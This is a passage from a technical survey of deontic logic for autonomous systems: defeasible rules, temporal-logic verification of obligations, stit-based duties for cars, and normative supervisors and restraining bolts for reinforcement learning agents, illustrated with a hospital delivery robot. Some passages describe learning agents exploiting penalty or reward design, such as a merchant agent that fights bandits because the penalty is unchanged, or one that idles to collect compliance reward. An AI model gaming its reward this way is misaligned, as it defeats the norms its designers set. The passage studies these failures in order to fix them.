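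Exceptions also require someone to add priorities. If the hospital orders the robot to enter with an emergency drug, discarding either R1 or the order restores consistency. The cautious version of the logic keeps only what these two options have in common, so it gives no instruction about entering. An inspector may also want a derivation, not just an answer. *A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT* states that the constrained version has no known proof theory, although Parent cites work that approaches it through argumentation.

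### Letting rules defeat each other

Defeasible deontic logic builds the priorities in. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, and Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a doctoral thesis, describe closely related versions. A theory consists of facts, rules and a list of which rules beat which. The rules come in three kinds:

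- Strict rules (→), whose conclusion always follows from their conditions.
- Defeasible rules (⇒), whose conclusion follows unless something defeats it.
- Defeaters (⇝), which can block a conclusion but never establish one.

A letter after the arrow shows whether the rule creates an obligation (O) or a permission (P). To prove a conclusion, the program finds a rule for it whose conditions hold. It then lists every rule for the opposite conclusion and shows that each one either doesn't apply or is overridden by a stronger rule.

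Governatori and colleagues encode a section of Australian credit law that resembles the hospital's rules: nobody may engage in credit activities, whoever does so pays a penalty, and a licence permits them. On that pattern, R1 to R3 become:

- r1: treatment ⇒O ¬enter
- r2: O¬enter, enter ⇒O remedy
- r3: treatment, drug ⇒P enter
- r3 > r1

Here "remedy" stands for leaving and alerting a nurse. The first condition of r2 is an obligation, so r2 applies only if the program has proved that the robot must stay out and the robot has entered anyway.

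Suppose nobody is treating a patient. The only rule against entering is r1, and its condition is not among the facts, so the search for a prohibition fails. The conditions of r3 don't hold either. The robot may enter, but only because nothing forbids it.

During a treatment, if the robot has no drug on board, r1 applies. The only opposing rule, r3, does not apply because its second condition is not met, so the robot is forbidden to enter. If it enters anyway, O¬enter is still provable, because an obligation in this logic does not imply that it is fulfilled. Both conditions of r2 then hold and no rule opposes it, so the robot ought to leave and alert a nurse.

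When a treatment is under way and the drug is on board, r1 and r3 both apply and conflict. Since r3 has priority, the program proves a permission to enter and refutes the prohibition. O¬enter is then no longer provable, so r2 doesn't apply after the entry. The rule therefore doesn't need the condition "and no drug", which the earlier formula for R2 required.

Governatori and colleagues also provide a shorter notation, the reparation chain. The rule treatment ⇒O ¬enter ⊗ remedy means that during treatment the robot must stay out and, failing that, must carry out the remedy. Chains and separate rules differ in what counts as compliance. In their example, a customer must pay within seven days, or else pay 5% interest, or else 10%. A customer who pays the 10% has complied with the contract if it is written as one chain, but has violated two clauses if each duty is a separate rule. A hospital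 should prefer separate rules, since a robot that enters and then apologises has still disturbed a patient. In a chain, the first duty also counts as violated unless the facts list its fulfilment, so a robot still in the corridor would start alerting nurses if its fact list omitted "has not entered".

The logic is fast because its language is limited. The time needed to compute every conclusion grows in proportion to the size of the theory, and Neufeld reports that the theorem prover SPINdle handles thousands of rules in under three seconds. Rules can contain simple statements and their negations but not "or", so someone writing a rule that requires "deliver the parcel or return it" has to invent a single term for the whole phrase.

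The table compares the three families on the tests from the previous section and on exceptions. All three avoid the Good Samaritan paradox if the author puts the robbery in the condition.

| Test | Ranked worlds | Input/output | Defeasible rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chisholm's paradox | Passes, without factual detachment | Reusable output fails; constraints repair it | Passes; a priority settles any clash |
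| Forrester's paradox | Passes | Passes with constraints | Passes; duties do not spread to their consequences |
| Ross's paradox | "Post or burn" still follows | "Post or burn" still follows | Cannot arise without "or" |
| Conflicting duties | Everything becomes obligatory, except in some variants | Cautious output drops both duties | Drops both unless one has priority |
| Exceptions | Forbids the exceptional case | Needs added priorities | Passes, using priorities |

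Defeasible deontic logic is the best fit for rules like R1 to R3, but a ranking is more useful to a planner that must choose the least bad of several violations.

### What a silent detector permits

The robot has a weak permission to enter an ordinary room, meaning that nothing forbids it, and a strong permission to enter with an emergency drug, meaning that a norm grants it. Von Wright drew this distinction in 1963, and Governatori and colleagues illustrate strong permission with the sign "No admittance. Authorised personnel only". In their logic a strong permission implies a weak one, but not the reverse. Some theorists doubt that the distinction matters. Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin, for instance, argued that there is only one prescriptive sense of permission, and that "weak" and "strong" merely describe how the permission arises in a system of norms.

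The distinction matters for a robot with a detector because the program grants weak permission when it finds no prohibition that applies, which can happen because a rule is missing or because a fact is missing. Suppose a nurse is changing a dressing behind a curtain and the detector reports nothing. "Treatment" is not among the facts, so the program discards r1 and permits the robot to enter, following the same steps as for the empty room. With the constructed detector, this happens in one treatment out of twenty.

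A forgotten priority has a similar effect. If the author leaves out r3 > r1, neither rule defeats the other when the drug is on board. The program can't prove either the prohibition or the permission, so entry is weakly permitted. That suits the hospital here, but a missing priority would also leave the robot free to enter in a conflict where staying out mattered more.

The hospital can reverse the default by forbidding entry in general and granting permissions for particular cases:

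- r1′: ⇒O ¬enter
- r3′: drug ⇒P enter
- r4: clear ⇒P enter
- r3′ > r1′ and r4 > r1′

The condition "clear" means that the detector has positively found that nobody is treating a patient. Without that finding, the prohibition now stays in place. The robot therefore stays out when the curtain blocks the camera's view or the camera is broken, and some deliveries will not arrive. This works only if the detector can return "undecided" as well as "treatment" and "clear". If the engineers define "clear" as the absence of an alarm, the new rules give the same verdicts as the old ones. The reversal also doesn't help when the detector confidently reports "clear" during a treatment.

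### Robots that reason about their duties

Maranhão, Peterson and colleagues (2023) write in the preface to the conference proceedings *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems* that research on ethical machines seems to have overlooked deontic paradoxes and conflicting norms. A few projects, however, built on deontic logic from the start.

In work from 2005 and 2006, Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello encoded a stit logic, a logic of what agents bring about, in a theorem prover. They imagined two robots looking after two hospital patients, one on life support and the other in need of costly pain medication. The prover derived what the robots would do under several ethical codes, including a harsh one that sacrificed the patients for the benefit of others. This showed that a machine can check a code's consequences before anyone installs it. The researchers typed in the patients'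 conditions and the effects of each action as premises.

Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu later worked with a richer system, the deontic cognitive event calculus, which has operators for what agents perceive, know, believe and intend. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) they used it to formalise the principle that harm can be acceptable as a side effect even when it would be wrong as a means. Their program accepted diverting a runaway trolley from a group of people and rejected pushing someone into its path. Under the calculus's rules, an agent knows whatever it perceives, and whatever it knows is true, so it can't perceive that a room is empty when a nurse is treating a patient there.

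Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, from the late 2000s, is a component that can stop a military robot from firing. It allows lethal force only if no constraint forbids it and at least one constraint requires it, so weak permission, the mere absence of a prohibition, is not enough. In one simulated test, it stopped a drone from attacking fighters gathered in a cemetery. The simulation supplied the fighters and the cemetery, so the test did not show whether a real drone would recognise either.

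LogiKEy, which Christoph Benzmüller, Xavier Parent and Leendert van der Torre presented in 2020, is a workbench for designing rules, not a robot controller. It translates deontic logics into higher-order logic, a very expressive general-purpose logic, so that existing provers can test the same rules under several logics. In one example, the rules require firms to process personal data lawfully and to erase whatever they processed unlawfully, and the user adds the premise that a firm has processed some data unlawfully. Simpler tools can also catch mistakes. In *Deontic Logic for Human Reasoning* (2014), Furbach and Schon used the prover Hyper to show that a set of rules about punishing theft, which has the form of Chisholm's paradox, is inconsistent in standard deontic logic.

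*Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus* (Claßen and Delgrande, 2020) comes closest to what the delivery robot needs. The situation calculus is a logic that describes situations by the actions that led to them, and robot planners have long used it. Claßen and Delgrande apply duties to actions and rank the results. For Forrester's murderer, any action other than murder has rank 0, a gentle murder has rank 1 and any other murder has rank 2. They turn these ranks into a penalty that an ordinary planner can add up and minimise, without a special deontic reasoner. The same method handles the rule "if the robot enters during a treatment, it must enter slowly", since staying out would have rank 0, a slow entry 1 and a fast entry 2.

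Their definitions also remove two other paradoxes. An obligatory action must cover all the best outcomes and no others, so a duty to post a letter doesn't imply a duty to post or burn it. A permitted action must lead only to best outcomes, so permission to wait in the corridor or the storeroom implies permission to wait in either. Exceptions remain a problem. In their version of Horty's example, people should not eat with their hands unless they are eating pizza, and the system implies that people should generally avoid pizza.

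Claßen and Delgrande prove theorems and work through examples but run no experiments. To turn rules into penalties, they require the planner's theory to always determine whether a rule's condition can be met. They leave aside conditions "about whose truth value the agent is ignorant", and none of their examples has a condition that depends on a changing fact about the world. R1 has such a condition, namely that a treatment is under way.

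### The case for explicit rules

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello wanted their "logicist" approach to produce robots that take only permissible actions and perform all their obligatory ones. The robots should also be able to prove that an action is permissible, and people should be able to put the proof into ordinary English. Neufeld similarly wants an observer of a learning agent to be able to judge whether an action complied, extract the norms behind that judgement, and demonstrate the reasoning. A trained network without explicit norms offers little help with the last two, so Neufeld adds a supervisor that checks the agent's actions with SPINdle.

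A proof based on wrong facts can lead to a wrongful entry, but it still helps an engineer find the fault. It shows that r1 was present and that "treatment" was missing from the facts, so once a nurse confirms that there was a treatment, the engineer knows that the detector needs repair.

Explicit rules are also easy to amend. If the hospital decides that the robot must never enter an isolation room, even with an emergency drug, someone can add isolation ⇒O ¬enter and give it priority over the drug rule. Every verdict about other rooms stays the same. Neufeld counts the ability to handle changing norms among the main requirements for a norm-following agent. But "isolation" is a new term, and the rule will never apply until the robot has a map or a detector that supplies it as a fact.

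## Verifying that a system meets its obligations

Explicit rules help an engineer find the cause of a wrongful entry after it happens, while verification tries to rule the entry out beforehand. The usual method is model checking. A model checker takes a model of the system and a formula, and tests the formula against every behavior the model allows. It either confirms that the formula always holds or returns a counterexample, which is a sequence of states that violates the formula.

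The formulas come from temporal logic. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a single run, meaning an infinite sequence of labelled states:

- □p: p holds now and always.
- ◇p: p holds now or at some later point.
- Xp: p holds in the next state.
- p U q: p holds until q does.

Richer logics can also express "on every run" and "on some run" (CTL*) or put bounds on probabilities (PCTL).

For the constructed hospital robot, R1 with its exception becomes □(treatment ∧ ¬drug → ¬enter). If "enter" labels every state in which the robot is inside the room, a model checker may return a run in which the robot enters an empty room and a nurse then begins a treatment beside it. The engineer must either redefine "enter" as crossing the threshold or give the robot a duty to leave when a treatment begins. Ordinary testing easily misses such runs because they depend on an unlucky order of events.

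### Whether temporal logic can express an obligation

Since good model checkers for LTL already exist, it is tempting to write norms directly in LTL. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that this may misrepresent them. He invents a privacy act with three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it excuses the collection.
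3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

In the formulas below, A stands for collecting personal information, B for destroying it, C for a court order and D for collecting medical information. Governatori translates "forbidden" as "never happens". He translates "permitted" as "eventually happens", because permission is the dual of obligation in deontic logic and ◇ ("eventually") is the dual of □ ("always"). The prohibition in section 3 becomes □¬A → □¬D.

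Suppose a firm without a court order collects both kinds of information and then destroys the personal information. This run satisfies all of Governatori's formulas. The formula □¬A → □¬D is trivially true because the firm did collect personal information, which makes □¬A false. But the firm had no permission to collect medical information. About a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, told Governatori without hesitation that collecting it was illegal.

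Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in the translation, because "permitted" doesn't mean "will eventually happen". They write formulas for the runs instead of the norms:

- Fully compliant: □(C ∨ (¬A ∧ ¬D))
- Weakly compliant: ◇(¬C ∧ A) ∧ □(¬C ∧ A → ◇B) ∧ □(¬C → ¬D)
- Violating: ◇(¬C ∧ (D ∨ (A ∧ ¬◇B)))

Every run satisfies exactly one of the three, and the firm's run is a violation because it contains a state with D and without C.

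Governatori had already conceded that his example refutes only one formalisation. His remaining objection is that people must work out which runs are legal before they can write such formulas, and that checking a system against formulas derived from its own legal runs is uninformative. The first point is right, though a theorem prover can help work out which runs are legal. The second doesn't apply to Alechina and colleagues' formulas, which come from the act alone, so a new system can fail to satisfy them.

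Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni (2022), in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, settle part of the dispute with a short proof that no LTL formula can stand for an obligation:

1. Suppose a formula φ stands for O(p|q) and is true of exactly the runs that comply with it.
2. Take a run that complies. φ is true of it.
3. ¬φ must stand for "p is not obligatory when q", which is a permission.
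4. Nobody can violate a permission, so this run complies with it as well, and ¬φ is also true of the run.
5. φ and ¬φ can't both be true of one run, so there is no such formula.

The proof works because denying that a rule exists is different from denying that anyone kept it. LTL can still express that a rule is never breached. For O(p|q), the formula is □(q → p), which Neufeld and colleagues call a compliance specification.

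They also give an algorithm that derives these specifications from rules in defeasible deontic logic. It goes through every possible set of labels, uses a theorem prover to find which obligations hold, and forbids each set that leaves one unfulfilled. With the predicates "treatment", "drug" and "enter", there are eight sets, and only {treatment, enter} breaks R1. Twenty predicates give more than a million sets, although the algorithm needs to run only once. The general formula in the paper includes only the predicates present in a forbidden set. For the hospital, that would give □¬(treatment ∧ enter), which also forbids emergency deliveries, so the conjunction has to include ¬drug as well.

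The method handles exceptions, priorities between conflicting norms, and constitutive norms, which are rules about what counts as what. Actions are somewhat harder to encode because the labels describe only states. In the test game, a merchant gathers resources in a forest, and the researchers encode "extract wood from a tree" as the merchant being on a square with a tree now and on a square with wood at the next step. A ban on extraction could therefore also stop the merchant from walking from a tree to a neighbouring square that already has wood.

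Contrary-to-duty obligations are a more serious problem. If the specification requires full compliance, R2 has no effect, since a robot that never breaks R1 never triggers it. If weak compliance is enough, R1 usually has no effect, since a robot that enters, leaves and alerts a nurse passes, as does one that stays out. In the game, the merchant must avoid dangerous areas and negotiate with bandits if it enters one. When full compliance was required, the merchant could not leave home, because every way out led through a dangerous area. Under weak compliance, its best route went through both dangerous areas. A supervisor that consulted the norms at every step produced the behaviour the researchers wanted.

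A verifier can avoid this problem by checking the two rules separately. If the robot can break R1 but always leaves and alerts a nurse afterwards, the verifier can report both facts to an inspector. The formula for R2 needs a deadline, such as X(¬enter ∧ alert), because an alert next week would satisfy ◇alert. Compliance conditions are therefore enough for checking fixed rules against a known model, but not for working out what follows when someone amends a rule or for choosing between two breaches. Engineers already use them to monitor traffic rules and safety properties. Some laws also combine time with contrary-to-duty obligations. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* finds duties in the Act that arise when someone stops meeting a requirement.

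### Choices, histories and dominance

An LTL formula describes what happens but not who brings it about. "The car changes lanes" is true of a car that steers into the next lane and of one that skids into it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, want a logic that separates what a car will do, what it can do, what it sees to, and what it ought to do. They use a stit logic ("sees to it that") called Dominance Act Utilitarianism, which the philosopher John Horty developed. Its main definitions are:

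- Time is a tree of moments that branches towards the future. A **history** is one complete path through the tree.
- An **action** at a moment is the set of histories that remain possible after the agent takes it.
- An agent **sees to it** that A if A is true in every history of its chosen action. A "deliberative" version adds that A must not have been inevitable.
- Every history has a numerical value. One action **dominates** another if, whatever the other agents do, all its histories are at least as good as the other action's, and the reverse is not true.
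- An action is **optimal** if no other action dominates it. The agent **ought to see to it** that A if every optimal action guarantees A.

Suppose the constructed robot is outside a room during a treatment, without an emergency drug. It can wait or enter, and the nurse can carry on or finish. Each combination leads to one history, with these values:

| | Nurse carries on | Nurse finishes |
|---|---|---|
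| Robot waits | 4 | 9 |
| Robot enters | 0 | 5 |

Waiting is better in both columns, so it dominates entering and is the only optimal action. The robot therefore ought to see to it that it stays out. If the hospital values fast deliveries more and changes the 5 to 10, neither action dominates, both are optimal, and the robot no longer has an obligation to stay out. The nurse's chance of finishing makes no difference, because dominance does not depend on probabilities.

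An advantage of this approach is that the same numerical values determine both the original duties and the duties after a breach. In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's example, a car is behind a slower one on a two-lane road. The best histories are those where it stays behind, so it ought to stay behind. If it pulls out anyway, the best remaining histories are those where it returns to its lane within two time steps, so it then ought to return. They point out that in temporal logic a designer would have to write the second rule by hand. With this approach, the designer has to choose values that produce it, and as the hospital example shows, changing one value can remove a duty without anybody deleting a rule.

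### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Intel's Mobileye division proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules meant to prevent all accidents if every car follows them. Its six rules, in brief, are:

1. Do not hit a car from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.
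6. You need not wait forever for a perfect gap before changing lanes.

In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) formalised rules 1, 2, 3 and 6. They left out rule 4, the only one that concerns what the car can see, and rule 5, because they considered both too vague.

Even the short rules allowed several readings. Rule 1 can mean that the car ought to ensure there is no rear-end collision, or only that it ought not to deliberately ensure one. The first duty lapses when a collision becomes unavoidable, while the second remains and is trivially fulfilled. The first is also very demanding over a long period, because few actions can guarantee that no collision will ever follow. The 2020 paper treated rule 6 as an obligation not to wait for a perfect gap, but the 2021 paper made it a permission. A cautious car would break the rule only on the 2020 reading.

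Their first version of rule 3 required every car to ensure that it does not proceed unless all the others give way. From this they derived the odd result that a skidding car that can't help proceeding ought to see to it that the others give way, because that is the only way left to satisfy the rule. Their replacement requires that a car without the right of way never proceeds. This has the same logical form as the first version: either the car does not proceed or it has the right of way. The same derivation therefore gives a skidding car a duty to ensure that it has the right of way.

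The consequence they stress most concerns accidents between other cars, which RSS does not make a car responsible for:

1. Suppose a car could deliberately bring about an accident between two others.
2. If it ensures that it does not do this, it refrains.
3. RSS allows the car to refrain from refraining, since the accident isn't its concern.
4. In this logic, refraining from refraining is equivalent to doing.
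5. So RSS allows the car to bring about the accident.

They sensibly conclude that RSS needs refinement, but their proof does not fully cover their examples, in which a car brakes repeatedly or changes lanes suddenly and another driver overreacts. Such behaviour makes an accident more likely without guaranteeing it, and the deliberative operator in the proof applies only when the behaviour guarantees the outcome.

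### Checking which obligations a system has

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's model checker determines whether a system has an obligation, which is different from whether it fulfils it. The input is an automaton with labelled states and a numerical weight on each transition, plus a way of combining the weights into the value of a run. The algorithm has four steps:

1. For each action available at the start, build a copy of the automaton in which every run begins with that action.
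2. Find the best and worst value of any run in each copy.
3. Discard an action if its best value is lower than another action's worst.
4. Use an ordinary model checker to test whether all the remaining actions guarantee A. If they do, the system has the obligation.

Step 3 compares whole ranges of values, so the way an engineer models other agents can change the result. In the first hospital table, the value of waiting ranges from 4 to 9 and the value of entering from 0 to 5. If the engineer models the nurse as part of an unpredictable environment, these ranges overlap, so the algorithm keeps both actions and finds no duty to stay out. It finds the duty only if it compares the actions separately for each of the nurse's choices, as the definition of dominance does.

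They tried the program on a published controller that merges a car onto a highway. It found no obligation to avoid collisions, except in a state where the car had safely given up merging. Another driver can always crash into the car, so none of the car's actions guarantees safety, and in this logic an agent has no duty to ensure what it can't guarantee. They then added a second car that usually avoids collisions and gave yielding a high weight. At the point where the two cars could collide, the controller had an obligation to avoid a collision in the next step. With different weights, not yielding was also optimal, so the obligation disappeared and the controller was permitted to drive aggressively.

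The running time grows roughly in proportion to the size of the automaton but exponentially with the length of the formula. For conditional obligations, it also grows exponentially with the number of steps needed to settle whether the condition holds. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas report no running times, and the highway automaton has only a few states. Combining automata for several cars multiplies their numbers of states, so heavy traffic would soon produce a very large model.

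### Obligations from rewards, and rewards under obligations

Reinforcement learning agents usually maximise expected reward, so dominance doesn't fit them well. In *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2022) replace dominance with expected value and call the result Expected Act Utilitarianism. An agent then ought to ensure an outcome when every action with the highest expected value guarantees it. In the hospital table with the 10, let p be the probability that the nurse finishes. Waiting has an expected value of 4 + 5p and entering has an expected value of 10p, so the robot ought to stay out if p is below 0.8 and enter if p is above 0.8.

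These "obligations" describe what the reward favours, so in von Wright's terms they are closer to descriptions than to norms. If one conflicts with R1, the engineer should correct the reward. They are useful for debugging because a reward function is hard to read. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas imagine a designer who expects a nurse robot to have an obligation to help patients and discovers that it also has an obligation to sometimes speed away afterwards.

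Even a small system can have more than 100,000 obligations, most of them trivial. Their tool therefore learns which ones interest the designer, who rates examples from 0 to 100. In a pilot study, four graduate students examined an agent that had to cross a small grid without falling off a cliff. They rated the tool's suggestions 66 on average and random obligations 13. A study with four evaluators and a toy problem shows only that the search can work.

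Makarova and Abbas work in the other direction, from a logical constraint to behaviour that satisfies it. Their algorithm starts with a policy that meets the constraint, such as having at least an 85% chance of reaching the goal without passing through a hazard. It then goes through the states one by one, changing an action if this increases the expected reward and keeps the probability of success from that state above the threshold. They state a theorem that, without random exploration, the final policy satisfies the constraint and cannot be improved by any single permitted change.

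The proof has a gap, because meeting the threshold at each changed state doesn't ensure that the policy meets it from the start. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and a robot has a 50% chance of reaching a junction and otherwise fails. At the junction, one route always succeeds, while the other has a higher reward but succeeds only half the time. The robot begins with the safe route, so its overall probability of success is 0.5. The algorithm allows a switch to the other route because 0.5 meets the threshold at the junction. The overall probability then falls to 0.25. An engineer should therefore check the final policy again with a model checker, as Makarova and Abbas did in their experiments. They tested models with four and six states, each of which took less than a fifth of a second. On the six-state model, the algorithm got stuck on suboptimal policies. With random exploration and the hazard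 constraint, it found the best policy in at most 42 of 100 runs.

### Agent programs and normative requirements

Another approach is to verify the program that makes the decisions. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster did this in 2016 for agents programmed in terms of beliefs, goals and plans, using examples of unmanned aircraft in emergencies. An ethical policy ranks principles by importance, and each emergency plan lists the principles it would break. If every plan breaks a principle, the agent should choose the least unethical one. A model checker ran the agent program with different combinations of incoming information and verified that the agent never chose a plan when it believed a less unethical one was available. The proof does not show that the agent's beliefs are true.

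Requirements for care robots often come from lawyers, clinicians and ethicists who don't write formulas. Researchers call them SLEEC requirements, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. In 2023, Sinem Getir Yaman and colleagues presented a language for expressing these requirements as rules, with methods for finding conflicts and redundancies among the rules and verifying that an agent complies with them. They applied it to a firefighting drone and a robot that helps people dress.

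The rules consist of a general case followed by exceptions. *Towards Incorporating Normative Requirements In Autonomous Systems Using Datalog* (Mirani, 2025) gives the example of a care robot that must open a window when a user asks. If the user is underdressed, the robot must keep the window shut and explain why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case the robot must open the window. Mirani extends FRET, a NASA tool for writing requirements in structured English, to translate these rules into LTL and Datalog, a language for fast logical inference.

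The order of exceptions matters because, in Mirani's translation, a later exception counts only if all the earlier ones apply. Suppose somebody replaces the last clause with "unless there is smoke outside, in which case keep it shut". If a fully dressed user asks, the first exception doesn't apply, so the smoke exception has no effect and the robot opens the window. Mirani notes that the rule format can be read in two ways, which give priority to different clauses. Rule writers should therefore test each exception by itself.

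The Datalog program can also monitor the robot while it runs. It derives the current obligations from observations, compares them with what the robot did, and reports a violation if an obligatory action is missing. So far the rules can't include deadlines or require actions in a particular order. Like the delivery robot's log, the monitor can't show a violation that depends on a fact the sensors missed.

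### What a proof of compliance establishes

A successful model check proves that every run of one model, with its given labels, satisfies one formula. The labels may hide part of what the rule's author cares about. In the RSS study, rule 2 becomes a duty to ensure that no cut-in is reckless, but the formalisation leaves the predicate "reckless" undefined. The highway automaton labels states in which the car has been given the right of way. A real car would have to infer this, perhaps from how another driver slows down.

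To apply such a proof to the constructed hospital robot, write "detected" for the detector's report of a treatment. The argument is then:

1. □(detected ∧ ¬drug → ¬enter), which a model checker can prove about the controller.
2. □(treatment → detected), which is an assumption about the detector.
3. □(treatment ∧ ¬drug → ¬enter), which is R1 and follows from 1 and 2.

The second line is false, because the detector misses 5% of treatments. A model that uses the single predicate "treatment" for both the fact and the report assumes this line without stating it. If the engineer uses separate predicates and drops the assumption, the model checker can return a counterexample in which a treatment is under way, the detector does not report it and the robot enters. Including the detector's error rates in the model would turn the yes-or-no question about R1 into a question about probability.

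## Training an agent to follow norms

A model checker examines existing behaviour, but a reinforcement learning agent has to find its behaviour by trial and error as it seeks reward. An engineer who wants the agent to respect R1 must therefore bring the rule into that search. Researchers at TU Wien in Vienna have developed two ways to do this. The normative supervisor runs a theorem prover alongside the agent, and normative restraining bolts turn each norm into a penalty.

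### The normative supervisor

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, introduced the supervisor in 2021 and tried it on a "vegan" version of Pac-Man, in which the player must not eat ghosts. At every step of the game:

1. The supervisor turns the labels of the current state into facts.
2. It adds the norms, written as rules of defeasible deontic logic, and a rule that the agent can take only one action at a time.
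3. The prover SPINdle works out which actions are forbidden.
4. The supervisor removes those actions, and the agent picks the most rewarding of the rest.

If every action breaks a norm, the supervisor keeps the actions that conflict with the fewest rules.

*Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) gives a version that also records every predicate missing from the labels as false. In the constructed hospital example, if the detector missed a treatment, this version would record as a fact that no treatment is under way.

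Filtering also comes too late to help with planning. Neufeld describes a self-driving car whose route leads through a private road. The supervisor stops the car at the entrance, and the car has to turn back. If the road leading there is one-way, the car must break one of the two rules, even though a different route would have broken neither. This happens because the car learned its route without the norms and the supervisor checks only one step ahead.

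*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) therefore uses the supervisor during training. The agent chooses freely but receives a penalty whenever the prover shows that its action was forbidden. In one version, the agent tracks these penalties separately from the game's rewards and compares actions on compliance first. The size of the penalty then makes no difference, since multiplying every penalty by ten doesn't change which action ranks first.

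This method is weak because the penalty for breaking two norms at once is no larger than for breaking one. The merchant from the earlier experiments must stay out of dangerous areas and, if bandits attack it there, must negotiate by handing over its goods. When the map forced the merchant through a dangerous area, it fought the bandits, because it would receive the penalty anyway and fighting saved the goods. The hospital robot would have the same reason to ignore R2. Once inside a treatment room, it would receive the same penalty at that step whether or not it alerted a nurse.

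Neufeld's 2024 solution is to count violations. The agent first minimises the expected number of steps on which it breaks any norm, giving later steps less weight. Among the remaining actions, it takes those that break the fewest norms now, and only then considers reward. The merchant now negotiates. On a map with four dangerous areas, it also entered one it could have avoided, because the way round led through two others. The same ordering would allow a hospital robot to disturb one patient to avoid disturbing two later, which settles a moral question without anyone having written a rule about it.

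Running a prover at every step is slow, so Neufeld also precomputes a table of the number of violations for each combination of labels and action. For the merchant, this took about half a second and cut training time by 99.5%. But the table doubles in size with each predicate in the rules. The supervisor also checks only one moment at a time, so it can't enforce a deadline such as "before sunset".

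### Norms as violation formulas

Restraining bolts, named after the *Star Wars* device that keeps droids obedient, can handle deadlines. In the original version, which Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues published in 2019, an engineer describes the desired behaviour in temporal logic and the agent receives a reward whenever its behaviour so far satisfies the formula. In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan showed that this can backfire with conditional norms. They instead wrote formulas that describe violations and penalised the agent when one came true.

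The idea goes back to the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 defined obligation in terms of necessity and a sanction, so that p is obligatory if, necessarily, a failure of p brings a sanction. In a learning agent, the engineer can supply the sanction as a negative reward. This also removes the need to express the obligation as a formula of linear temporal logic, which has been proved impossible. The formula only has to describe the breach, and the penalty gives the agent an incentive to avoid it.

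Neufeld and colleagues give violation formulas for three types of obligation, where β is the trigger, α is what the norm requires and δ is a deadline:

- **Punctual:** α must hold whenever β does. The violation is ◇(β ∧ ¬α), meaning that at some point β holds without α.
- **Maintenance:** once β occurs, α must hold until δ. The violation is ◇(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)), meaning that α fails before the deadline has passed.
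- **Achievement:** once β occurs, α must happen at least once before δ. The violation is ◇(β ∧ (¬α U δ)), meaning that the deadline arrives and α has not happened.

R1 is a punctual obligation with the violation formula ◇(treatment ∧ enter). To add the exception R3, the engineer writes a second formula, ◇(treatment ∧ drug ∧ enter), and attaches a reward the same size as the penalty, so the two cancel out.

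Rewarding compliance fails because an agent complies with a conditional norm whenever the condition is false. A robot standing in an empty corridor satisfies □(treatment → ¬enter). If it earned a reward at every step for complying, it could accumulate a high reward by standing there for as long as possible.

Neufeld and colleagues give a numerical example in which a merchant is in a dangerous area and a norm forbids taking wood from trees. The merchant earns 50 points for extracting each resource, 100 more for it at the market, and r for each step without a violation. Rewards lose 10% of their value for every step of delay. Obeying the norm earns more than taking the wood only if r is above 103.1. Walking on to the market earns more than staying with the bandits and failing to escape 15 times only if r is below 60.0, so no value of r meets both conditions. If the merchant instead loses r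 points for taking wood and earns nothing for leaving it alone, r must still exceed 103.1, but it has no upper limit.

### From a formula to a penalty

Whether the robot has missed a deadline depends on what it did earlier, which its current state may not show. Suppose the constructed hospital gives the alerting half of R2 a deadline: after a wrongful entry, the robot must alert a nurse before it leaves the ward. A restraining bolt enforces this in four steps:

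1. A program translates the violation formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads one set of labels at a time and moves between a few states. Here they are "nothing owed", "alert owed" and "violated".
2. The learning algorithm adds the automaton's state to the robot's own. "In the corridor, alert owed" and "in the corridor, nothing owed" become different situations, and the robot can learn to act differently in them.
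3. When the automaton reaches "violated", the robot pays the penalty.
4. The automaton then resets so that it can register the next violation. For punctual and achievement obligations, it goes back to its initial state. For maintenance obligations, it goes back to the state it was in just before the violation, because the duty is still in force.

Without the reset, a merchant that had crossed one dangerous area would have no reason to avoid the next.

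Each norm has its own formula and penalty, so a contrary-to-duty obligation stays separate from the rule it depends on, which it did not when a single temporal formula had to cover both. In one test, the merchant lost 5 points for entering a dangerous area and another 120 for failing to negotiate when attacked. It negotiated in the dangerous area it couldn't avoid and went around the other. The penalties work like a ranking of worlds, in which staying out carries no penalty, entering and negotiating loses 5 points, and entering and fighting loses 125.

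### Finding the right penalties

Neufeld and colleagues chose those penalties by trial and error. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) offers a way to calculate them. It uses multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL), in which an agent pursues several objectives and keeps a separate score for each. The method treats each norm as an objective, and the engineer only has to rank the norms by importance.

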